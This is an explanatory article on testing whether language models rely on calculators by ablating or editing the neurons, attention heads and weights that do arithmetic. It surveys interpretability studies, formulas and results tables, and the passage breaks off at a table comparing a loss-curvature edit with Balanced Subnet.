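# Impairing a language model's arithmetic to test whether it relies on a calculator

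## Why impair a model's arithmetic to find out whether it relies on a calculator?

Many language models can do sums on their own, though their reliability depends a good deal on the size of the numbers. Developers often also connect them to a calculator, an outside program that takes an expression from the model and returns the exact result as text. When a model with a calculator answers a problem correctly, the number may have come from the calculator or from the model's internal arithmetic, meaning calculation that the model does itself, without a tool.

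One way to separate the two is to damage the model's internal arithmetic on purpose, confirm that the model can still reason about problems, and see whether it still gets them right when it has the calculator. Such damage, made by intervening on the model itself, is called an impairment. Some published studies switch off the components that do arithmetic, and others measure how models use calculators. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure, so the test is a proposal that combines existing methods and is not yet established.

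### One word problem, step by step

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem: Weng earns 12 dollars for every hour of work and worked for 50 minutes. How much did Weng earn?

A model must first turn the story into an expression, 12 × (50/60). This step is called formulation, and the calculator doesn't help with it. If the model doesn't convert the units and sends 12 × 50, the calculator will correctly return 600, which is the wrong answer to the problem.

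Once the model has the expression, it can work out the answer itself or send the expression to the calculator. The sensible choice depends on how hard the arithmetic is. A set of practice environments in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) ranges from easy items such as 20 + 20 to hard ones such as (39006255142 × 342002902703) − 702386298. Calculating Weng's wages belongs near the easy end.

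To use the calculator, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that requests the tool. In the prompts of *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), for example, the model puts its expression between calculator markers, and the output appears between result markers, so (12 + 6) / 3 comes back as 6. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes the request; other software performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues writing, and nothing in this arrangement forces it to copy the result into its answer.

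Even this small problem therefore draws on five abilities that can fail separately: formulating the expression, calculating it internally, deciding whether to use the calculator, writing a call that the software accepts, and using the returned number in the answer. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school-style word problems with large numbers replacing the original small ones. The small model Llama3.2-3B called the calculator on 97% of the problems and scored 2% overall. When the researchers kept only its first calls, up to a fifth of the problems, and counted its unaided answers for the rest, its score rose to 14%. Using the calculator more lowered its score because it so often failed to work the tool's output into a correct answer.

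Cheng, Cao and colleagues separated formulation from calculation by posing the same problem in different forms. In one form the model had only to write the expression, and in another it received the expression and had only to calculate. When Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models answered immediately, they made more errors in calculating than in formulating. When the models could first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, accuracy at calculating rose by an average of 58.7 percentage points in four of them, while accuracy at formulating, with letters in place of the numbers, rose by only 6.7. Much of a model's internal arithmetic therefore happens in its written steps, so an impairment that blocks only the immediate answer would leave the model able to calculate in writing.

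### What a tool call leaves open

It is easy to run three questions together. Does the model call the calculator? Does it use the result? Would it fail without it?

Anyone with the transcripts can count a model's call rate, which is the share of needed calculations it sends to the calculator. But a call is poor evidence that the model needed the calculator. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each without any tool, and counted the calculator as necessary for a model wherever that model failed at least once. When they made a calculator available, Qwen3-8B called it on 1,526 problems that it had solved in all ten unaided runs and on 438 that it had not, so nearly four in five of its calls were for problems it could reliably solve by itself. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct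 made the opposite mistake and did not call the calculator on 1,559 problems where it had failed at least once. These models are far smaller than the strongest current ones and differ widely from each other, so the proportions are not a guide to models in general. But they are enough to show that need can't be inferred from the call rate.

It is harder to see whether the model uses the result. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They tested four models on four problem sets. In every combination, at least 15% of the wrong answers were cases they call "Tool Ignored", in which the code returned the correct result but the model gave a different number, taken from its own reasoning. In one case the code returned 17 and the model answered 18.

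A model that uses its own arithmetic instead of the calculator's result is exposed only when its answer is wrong. If the two figures match, the answer is the same whichever one the model used. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) avoids this problem with 750 tasks in which the tool returns a value that contradicts the one a model has probably memorised. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool but then failed to use the returned data on 30% of these tasks, compared with fewer than 2% for Grok-4.3. The tasks are look-ups, not arithmetic, but Soni's warning that a model that skips a needed tool and one that ignores the tool's result can have similar final accuracy also applies to calculators.

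Only a run without the calculator can show whether the model would fail without it. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, a mathematical treatment of how tools affect their users' skills, Krakauer (2026) uses "competence" to mean the performance that remains once the tool is gone. In the same sense, a language model's competence at a set of sums is its accuracy on them without a calculator.

Krakauer also defines reliance, as the user's propensity to hand a step over to the tool. For a language model, this is close to the call rate. That definition is too loose here because a model can call the calculator and then ignore the result. In a stricter sense, reliance is the extent to which correct answers depend on the calculator's results. High reliance in this sense is compatible with high competence, since a person who multiplies perfectly well may still copy every product off the screen.

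### Closing one of the two routes

It is hard to tell whether a model relies on a calculator when it is already good at arithmetic. Two models could both be flawless at two-digit multiplication and call the calculator on every problem, but one copies the number the calculator returns while the other writes the number it worked out internally. They have the same accuracy and call rate, and removing the calculator changes neither model's score. If we destroy the internal arithmetic of both and leave everything else alone, the copying model still answers correctly, while the other starts making mistakes even though the correct result is in its transcript.

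Harder problems would also make the arithmetic too hard for the model to do on its own, and Wu and colleagues include one such task, squaring numbers of up to 40 digits. But a model may well handle 20 + 20 differently from the square of a 22-digit number, and the source of the answer is in doubt for the problems the model can solve itself. Impairing the model's arithmetic lets researchers test it on those same problems.

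Neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way, inferring how the brain is organised from what patients lose and keep after an injury. Brain damage can cause acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate. *The Calculating Brain* (Nieder, 2025), a review of research on number and arithmetic, describes a patient who had trouble with simple problems such as 4 × 9 but could use arithmetic principles to work out the answer as 9 × 2 + 9 × 2. Another patient, after surgery for a tumour in the left parietal lobe, could still do some simple sums but could not answer the question "If 13 + 9 is 22, what is 9 + 13?" Because either ability can be lost while the other largely survives, calculating and understanding arithmetic must be at least partly separate.

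Clinicians also distinguish primary acalculia, a loss of the ability to calculate, from secondary acalculia, in which a patient fails at sums because of a deficit in something else, such as language, attention or memory. Researchers need to make the same distinction when they impair a language model's arithmetic. If the model fails at sums because it can no longer follow the question, the intervention has caused off-target damage, the loss of abilities it was not meant to remove, and the failures don't show whether the model relies on a calculator.

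Lesion studies of language models already exist. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set portions of five small models to zero and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Damage to different kinds of component changed the mixture of symptoms, not just their number. Roll and colleagues interpret a lesion as "a controlled stress test of model behavior", which doesn't necessarily show what the damaged part normally does.

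Lesions need some anatomy:

- Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that stay fixed while it answers questions.
- Activations are the numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text in front of it, so they change with every input.
- A layer is one stage of the computation; each layer in turn reads and updates a running list of numbers for every position in the text.
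- Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions, for instance from the two numbers in a sum to the place where the answer will go.
- Neurons are the small units in the rest of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately.

Researchers ablate parts of a model to test whether those parts cause a behavior. Ablation means switching a part off, either by setting its weights or output to zero or by replacing its output with an average value. The part can be an attention head or an MLP neuron, which are the basic units of intervention in *Weight Patching* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, distinguishes methods that only describe activations, which yield correlations, from methods that intervene, which can establish causes. A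 neuron may be active during every multiplication yet contribute nothing to the product. If multiplication fails when researchers switch the neuron off and little else does, there is much stronger evidence that the neuron contributes.

### The four conditions

The full test crosses two versions of the model, intact and impaired, with two settings, calculator available and calculator absent.

The intact model's accuracy without a calculator measures its competence. If it already fails most of the problems, it has little internal arithmetic to remove, so there is not much reason to impair it.

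Testing the intact model with a calculator shows how it ordinarily uses the tool. This test is needed even for sums the model can do unaided, because having a tool available can change a model's behaviour. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that an unnecessary tool cut the share of questions that six models answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the share dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although the model called the tool in fewer than one trial in twelve. If researchers did not test the intact model with and without the calculator, they would mistake a similar drop in the impaired model for an effect of the damage. Wu and colleagues run the calculator condition twice on intact models, once requiring a call and once leaving the choice to the model. This shows whether a model gains nothing from the calculator or would gain but does not call it.

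Testing the impaired model without a calculator shows what the impairment has damaged. Its accuracy on sums should collapse. If it does not, the model can still do arithmetic internally, and the test cannot show whether its answers come from that or from the calculator. Accuracy on whole word problems will fall too, because they contain sums, so experimenters also need a measure that excludes calculation, such as the version of the problem in which Cheng, Cao and colleagues ask only for the expression.

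Finally, the impaired model gets the calculator back. If its accuracy recovers, the calculator's results were enough for it to answer correctly, and the calculator gain (accuracy with the calculator minus accuracy without it) measures the recovery. If the model can still formulate problems but continues to answer incorrectly, the transcripts will show whether it made no call, wrote a faulty expression, or received the right number and gave a different one. Applying either finding to the intact model also requires assuming that the impairment did not change how the model uses the tool.

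## Which parts of a model do arithmetic, and what happens when they are switched off?

Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 11,008 MLP neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and about 350,000 neurons. Only a small share of these have much effect on the model's arithmetic, so anyone who wants to impair it has to find them first.

### Finding the components

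Researchers usually identify the parts of a model that do arithmetic by activation patching, which means replacing one component's activation with its value from a different problem and measuring how much the answer changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this method on four open models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, with Llama3-8B as their main case. Models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and in Llama3-8B every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. Given "226 − 68 =", the model therefore has to produce 158 in one step, without writing out any working.

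The researchers first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored its activations. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP layer with its stored value from 21 + 17. If the model then gave a lower probability to 158 or a higher probability to 38, that component carried information about the calculation.

To put a number on this they used a formula from earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues. Call the correct answer $r$ (here 158) and the answer to the other sum $r'$ (here 38). $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. The effect of the component is

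$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The first fraction is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the second is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the effect is half their sum minus 1, or 3.5. A component that changes neither probability scores 0. Because both fractions measure relative change, a very small starting probability can produce a very large score, so the ranking of components is more informative than the size of any one score. Nikankin and colleagues averaged the effect over 100 problems for each of the four operations, using only problems that the model had answered correctly.

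Very few attention heads matter for arithmetic. Each of these copies information from a single number or from the operator to the final position, the equals sign. Most of the MLP layers matter, and those in the second half of the model act at that final position. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the activations at each layer, and these succeeded only at the final position and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. The obvious targets for an impairment are therefore the few heads that deliver the numbers and the neurons in later layers that turn them into a result.

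Patching every neuron separately takes many runs, so Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, first estimated each neuron's effect with an approximation that takes less compute. They then ran the exact test only on the top 2,000 candidates in each layer.

### Zeros, averages and the faithfulness score

Patching replaces a component's information about one sum with information about another, while ablation removes the information. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts.

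The choice between zero and an average matters because zero may be a value that the component never normally has. Later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, and the model may fail for reasons largely unrelated to arithmetic. An average keeps the component at a typical level and removes only what distinguished this prompt from the others. What it removes therefore depends on which prompts are averaged. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over arithmetic prompts, so the replacement keeps whatever all sums have in common and removes only the details of the particular sum.

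They used mean ablation to test whether they had found a circuit, meaning a small set of components that together perform a task. They kept the candidate circuit running, mean-ablated everything else, and looked at the logit of the correct answer, which is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Dividing this by the highest logit of any token gives a normalised logit, $NL$. The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is then

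$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and 1 means that it does as well as the intact one.

The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B had an average normalised logit of 0.96 across the four operations. The normalised logit equals 1 whenever the correct answer ranks first, so an average of 0.96 means that another token ranked above the correct answer on some problems, though not necessarily on 4% of them.

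Faithfulness is also limited to showing that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that the model can do the task when little else is running. Impairing the model by removing the circuit works only if the circuit is necessary. If the model has a second way to reach the answer, removing even a perfectly faithful circuit may do little harm. Testing whether a circuit is necessary requires knockout experiments, in which researchers ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model in place.

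### A bag of heuristics

In the later MLP layers, Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the logits of answers that fit it. They found no sign of a step-by-step procedure like column addition. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when both numbers are equal, or when the result has a certain remainder after division. When the correct answer is 158, for example, each neuron that responds favours it only slightly, but their combined effect puts it ahead of every other number. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

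About 200 neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness on arithmetic. For each operation, about 45% of the important neurons are important for that operation alone.

In one experiment, the researchers zeroed all the neurons of a single heuristic type, such as those that respond when the first number is even. On sums that fit the pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. Accuracy didn't fall further because several other heuristics still supported the right answer, and some neurons don't respond to every sum that fits their pattern.

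In a second experiment, the researchers identified the heuristics that should apply to each sum and ablated the neurons that fitted them best. This did far more damage than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of its training, ablating 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers examined. But those neurons were different for every sum, so an impairment that stays in place for a whole test needs a larger set of neurons to cover the heuristics for all the sums in it.

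If this account is right, an impairment can be small, but it has to cover different kinds of rules and operations. Removing one kind of rule only makes the model worse at some sums, and removing neurons found using addition problems may leave much of its division intact. A model impaired in either way could still answer many of the test problems without the calculator.

### One digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that separate groups of neurons in the same layers compute the units, tens and hundreds digits of a result, even in models that represent 578 as a single token.

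They began by looking for neurons that respond to the digits in one position. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 share little besides 7 + 1 in the units. If a neuron's activity is similar for these three sums but different for sums with other units digits, the neuron probably has something to do with the units digit. A statistic called the Fisher score measures how well a neuron's activity separates sums grouped this way.

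They then replaced the activity of one group of neurons during one sum with its activity during another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons in the first sum receive their activations from the second, the answer should become 573, with the first two digits unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as predicted in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5% in the much larger Llama 3 70B, although the probabilities still shifted towards the expected digit.

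Carrying seems to happen outside the units neurons. The researchers recorded these neurons' activity on 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted it while the model was computing 347 + 231. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the inserted activity changed the units digit but mostly did not transfer the carried 1.

The two accounts are partly compatible. In a small sample of neurons, Baeumel and colleagues found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues would count both as heuristics. A neuron that appears to follow a rule about a range of results may just be a hundreds-digit neuron whose activity has been plotted against whole numbers.

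However, the accounts differ sharply on how many neurons are involved. For addition in Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups. Switching off more than half of a layer is unlikely to affect only arithmetic. The gap between 60.3% and 1.5% probably arises because the two methods measure different things. The Fisher score identifies neurons whose activity varies with a digit, while patching identifies neurons that change the answer when their activity changes. Many neurons could register a digit but contribute little to the sum, so the smaller set is the better starting point for impairing arithmetic.

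Both accounts come mostly from models that write a three-digit number in one step. Baeumel and colleagues found a different arrangement in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. When the model was about to write the first digit of a three-digit result, the hundreds group contained 70–90% of the MLP neurons in each layer and there was no units group, presumably because the model can work out the units digit later. Researchers therefore have to locate the arithmetic components again in each model they want to impair, rather than reuse a list of neurons from another model.

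### Switching off attention heads

The simplest ablation experiment switches off one attention head at a time. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) reports this experiment for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou set all of a head's weights to zero, tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, and restored the head before moving on to the next. The problems covered the four operations, with numbers written both as digits and as words.

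Switching off a single head lowered accuracy by 2% or less for 976 of the heads, and by 10% or more for only three. The table gives accuracy in percent for the intact model and with each of those three heads switched off.

| Problems | Intact model | Layer 17, head 22 off | Layer 15, head 9 off | Layer 14, head 19 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.8 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
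| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 93.2 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 13.8 |

One head in layer 17 accounts for more than half of the model's accuracy at addition but hardly affects division. The head in layer 14 has a large effect on division and little on addition. No single head has much effect on multiplication, and Yu and Ananiadou do not establish why.

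Yu and Ananiadou also traced how the layer 17 head affects the model's answer. For the problem 3 + 5, a neuron in layer 28 promotes the tokens "8", "eight" and their equivalents in other languages. Switching off the head reduced that neuron's activation from 6.21 to 0.95. This fits the account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which heads supply information and later neurons turn it into an answer. Yu and Ananiadou also ablated neurons rather than the head. When they ablated the 99 most important neurons for each one-digit addition or subtraction, the model got none of the problems right. Ablating all the other neurons from layer 17 upwards lowered accuracy by only 3.9%.

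*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) reports that further training of only 32 of a model's 1,024 heads improved its mathematics at least as much as further training of the whole model. This suggests that a few heads strongly influence mathematical performance, though it does not show that the model would fail without them.

Switching off one attention head doesn't impair arithmetic enough to test whether a model relies on a calculator. The test requires a model that can hardly add at all, and Llama-7B still gets 42.9% of two-digit additions right without its most important head.

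### Switching off neurons

Ablating neurons has come much closer to that. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) patched individual neurons in layers 16 to 31 of Llama3-8B and selected the 320 with the largest average effect on addition, about one in 700 of the neurons in those layers. When they set these neurons to zero, accuracy at addition fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they ablated 320 random neurons instead, accuracy was 92.1%, averaged over three draws.

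Switching off the same number of random neurons serves as a matched control, since researchers don't expect those neurons to do arithmetic. Without it, a collapse might only show that the model can't tolerate losing 320 neurons. But this control is easy to pass. If most neurons have little influence on any particular answer, switching off 320 at random would probably leave grammar and general knowledge intact too. The comparison therefore shows that the chosen neurons are unusually important for addition, but not that they are important only for addition. A harder control would use neurons that matter a great deal for some other task. Nikankin and colleagues partly did this in Pythia-6.9B by comparing the heuristic neurons for a given sum with randomly chosen heuristic neurons.

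Du, Zheng and colleagues also ran this ablation only on bare additions with results below 1,000. A test of calculator use needs word problems, and a model with a calculator has to write expressions in something like a programming language. If a model used one set of neurons for "120 + 16 =" and another for a story about apples, an impairment built on bare sums would not affect its arithmetic in the story.

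Naganna and colleagues looked for neurons that are important for arithmetic regardless of format in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They posed the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and short word problems, located the important neurons separately for each format, and kept those that appeared in all three lists. The lists shared the largest proportion of neurons when each included the top 50 to 100 per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

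They then kept only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers and replaced the rest with averages. This preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction once the set was large enough, but multiplication and division needed more neurons. When they instead ablated only the shared neurons, faithfulness fell rapidly in every format. Ablating equally many random neurons had little effect.

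A third experiment used calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, for example right as a word problem but wrong as a bare sum. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none.

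So impairing the shared neurons should damage a calculation however the problem is presented, at least in these models. But the word problems were very short. Each involved a single operation, and the model had to answer immediately with one token. Naganna and colleagues did not test models that write out a chain of thought, and they used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

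### An arithmetic feature set and a placebo

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does cover longer written solutions. The researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after extra training on mathematics problems, and they intervened on features instead of neurons or heads. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, usually spread over many neurons. Researchers find features by training a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. In this study the list had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at once.

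The researchers selected arithmetic features that met four criteria, such as being more active on difficult math prompts than on trivial ones. For comparison, they built a placebo set from features related to answer formatting. They ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations only at the tokens where it was active.

They measured accuracy on several standard sets of questions:

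- On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, ablating the arithmetic set lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%.
- On MATH-500, which contains harder competition-style problems, accuracy fell from 20.8% to 11.7%.
- Ablating the placebo set changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.
- On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ablating the arithmetic set cost about two points, and scores on a logic test and a science test hardly moved.

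Of the ablations here, this one comes closest to what the calculator test requires, because it damages mathematics and leaves other abilities nearly untouched. The damage is only partial, since the model kept about two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K. Elsewhere in the same results, the researchers list drops of 30 to 37 points on GSM8K and do not explain the difference. At least some of these drops must be measured from another baseline, because accuracy in the main comparison started at only 35.8%. The ablations were inconclusive in the models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

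In the sample solutions, the model with its arithmetic features ablated still wrote what looked like orderly reasoning, but it got intermediate results wrong and also corrupted the numbers it was supposed to calculate with. The corrupted numbers are a problem for anyone planning to add a calculator. A calculator would correct the wrong intermediate results, which the impairment is meant to cause, but it can't repair an expression with the wrong numbers in it.

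### Are arithmetic and language separate?

An impairment can be selective only if a model's arithmetic is reasonably separate from the rest of what it does. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. The tasks ranged from pure calculation, such as 2 × 1 + 3, to pure language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Intermediate tasks included restating an expression in words without working it out, and saying which part of 6 + 2 × 5 should be calculated first.

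For each task, the researchers identified a circuit, the 2.5% of connections between components that mattered most. They left those connections unchanged and replaced the activations on all the others with activations from a corrupted version of the prompt, which had a different correct answer. Then they tried each circuit on every other task. A score of 1 means the model did as well as when intact, and 0 means it did no better than on the corrupted prompt. The table shows part of the results for Qwen3-8B.

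| Circuit kept | Calculating | Restating an expression | Choosing the first step | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Restating an expression | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Choosing the first step | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

The calculation circuit is useless for grammar, which supports Kisako and colleagues' conclusion that calculation and grammar are largely separate. They compare this with findings on people, including patients with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic. The separation is less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where the calculation circuit scored 0.25 on subject–verb agreement.

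For a calculator test, restating an expression such as 2 × 1 + 3 is a more relevant task than choosing between "is" and "are", because a model that is about to use a calculator has to read a problem and write down an expression. The circuits for restating and calculation overlap a good deal. The restating circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, not far below the calculation circuit's 0.60. Some of this overlap may come from fixing the circuits at 2.5% of connections, which is probably more than restating needs. When the researchers made each circuit only as large as its own task required, the restating circuits scored much lower on calculation.

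Most of the scores also depend only on the first token of the answer, which in the restating task is the first number in the expression. The researchers repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-8B with complete answers, and the pattern for restating was broadly similar.

Like the faithfulness score, the method tests what a circuit can do when it is the only part running normally. Kisako and colleagues did not test language or formulation with the calculation circuit knocked out. Even if neither circuit can perform the other's task, two circuits may share a few connections that both tasks need, in which case removing one circuit would damage the other task. The separation they found makes a selective impairment plausible, but researchers still need to check each impaired model directly.

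### Steering towards a chosen wrong sum

Zeroing arithmetic neurons makes a model give wrong answers, but it doesn't determine which ones. Du, Zheng and colleagues tried to make Llama3-8B give a wrong answer of their choice. For example, the aim might be to make the model answer 120 + 16 with a number that ends in 7, instead of the correct answer, 136.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the last digit of the result from the activity of the 320 arithmetic neurons. Its weights show how strongly each neuron is associated with each digit. When they set the 50 neurons most strongly associated with a final 6 to zero, and the 50 most strongly associated with a final 7 to their average activity on sums whose results end in 7, the model changed its answer to 137.

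Across all pairs of digits, this worked in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens, but only 39.0% for the hundreds, even with 100 neurons. Some changes were much easier than others. Turning a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but turning it into a 4 worked only 29.9%. Success rates for the last digit were also lower in Llama3.2-3B (49.4%) and Llama3-70B (42.3%), and for subtraction in Llama3-8B (61.4%).

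Making a model produce a chosen error is better evidence of what its neurons do than making its accuracy collapse. Accuracy can fall to zero because the model can no longer add, but also because it can no longer process the question or produce numbers. If the model reliably gives an answer with the digit that the experimenters picked, the altered neurons must have a specific role in determining that digit. Baeumel and colleagues use a stricter test in their digit swaps, counting a success only when the other two digits stay correct.

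Steering could also make the results of a calculator test easier to interpret. If a model with ordinary damage answers 141 to a problem whose answer is 136, the error could have almost any source. But if experimenters steer the model's internal arithmetic towards 137 while the calculator returns 136, an answer of 137 suggests the model relied on its own arithmetic, and 136 suggests it relied on the calculator. None of these studies gave the steered model a calculator, so they did not test this idea.

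One practical difficulty is that experimenters need to know the correct answer in advance to choose which digit's neurons to suppress, and the intervention changes from one problem to the next. A more serious one is that these neurons raise the scores of number tokens just before the model writes a number. They might also do this when the model copies 136 from the calculator, in which case the intervention could change that to 137 too. A model that used the calculator faithfully would then appear to have ignored it. Experimenters could check for this by asking the steered model to copy numbers without calculating anything.

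## How can arithmetic be removed by changing a model's weights?

Researchers can also impair a model's arithmetic by changing its weights. The edited model runs on ordinary software, so an experimenter can connect it to a calculator in the same way as the original. Switching off neurons while a model runs, by contrast, requires extra software that intervenes at every step of the computation.

Two published edits reduce mathematical ability without further training. The first, a loss-curvature edit, was meant to stop models reproducing memorised text but also damaged arithmetic. The second, MathNeuro, targets mathematics directly. Other researchers have trained models to forget an operation or to give wrong answers.

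### Finding the directions that few texts use

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. A small change to the weights can affect the loss a lot or hardly at all, depending on the direction of the change, which is the particular combination of changes to many weights at once. The loss has high curvature in directions where it climbs steeply and is flat in directions where it hardly changes.

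*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings about single examples. When a model has memorised a passage, the loss on that passage is sharply curved in some directions, because a small change to the relevant weights ruins the exact recall. These directions differ from passage to passage, so when the loss is averaged over millions of words, a direction that matters for only one passage looks flat, while a direction the model uses for all kinds of text stays curved. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected that removing the flattest directions would stop the model reciting passages without harming its general abilities.

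Their edit changes one weight matrix $W$ at a time. The matrix turns a list of input activations, $a$, into a list of outputs. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded two things at each position: the inputs $a$, and the gradient $g$, which gives the amount by which the loss would change if each output changed slightly. They then averaged the products of these numbers over all positions to get two covariance matrices:

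$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

An entry of $A$ is large when two inputs tend to be active together, and an entry of $G$ is large when the loss tends to be sensitive to two outputs at the same time.

The next step is to find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is a pattern of inputs, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ gives the average strength of that pattern in the text. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ is a pattern of outputs, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the sensitivity of the loss to it. The researchers then rewrote the weights in terms of these patterns:

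$$C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The number $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly the matrix converts input pattern $j$ into output pattern $i$. Adding up all the terms $C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$ gives back $W$ exactly, so this step loses no information.

Each pair of patterns has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$, which is large only if the input pattern is common and the loss is sensitive to the output pattern. Researchers use this estimate, called K-FAC, because an exact calculation would need a table with a row and a column for every weight.

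Finally, the researchers ranked the pairs by curvature and kept the highest until they had a chosen share $\rho$ of the total. They set the other coefficients to zero and rebuilt the matrix from the set $S$ of pairs that remained:

$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Suppose a 2×2 matrix has output eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and input eigenvalues of 3 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the curvature requires only the first pair, while keeping 90% requires the first three. So $\rho$ controls the strength of the edit, and a modest cut in total curvature can remove most of the coefficients.

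Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2, an open model whose training text is public. In the version with 7 billion weights, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the curvature. They chose these settings because the edit then suppressed memorised text well while preserving the model's general performance. They did not tune the settings to damage arithmetic.

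### Arithmetic fell and logic did not

To measure memorisation, the researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it could recite and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on famous historical quotations. For comparison, they applied an earlier method, Balanced Subnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off to disrupt a given list of memorised passages.

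The table shows scores in percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and the tasks marked BBH come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

| Test | Intact | Loss-curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorised quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
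| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic (BBH) | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects (BBH) | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
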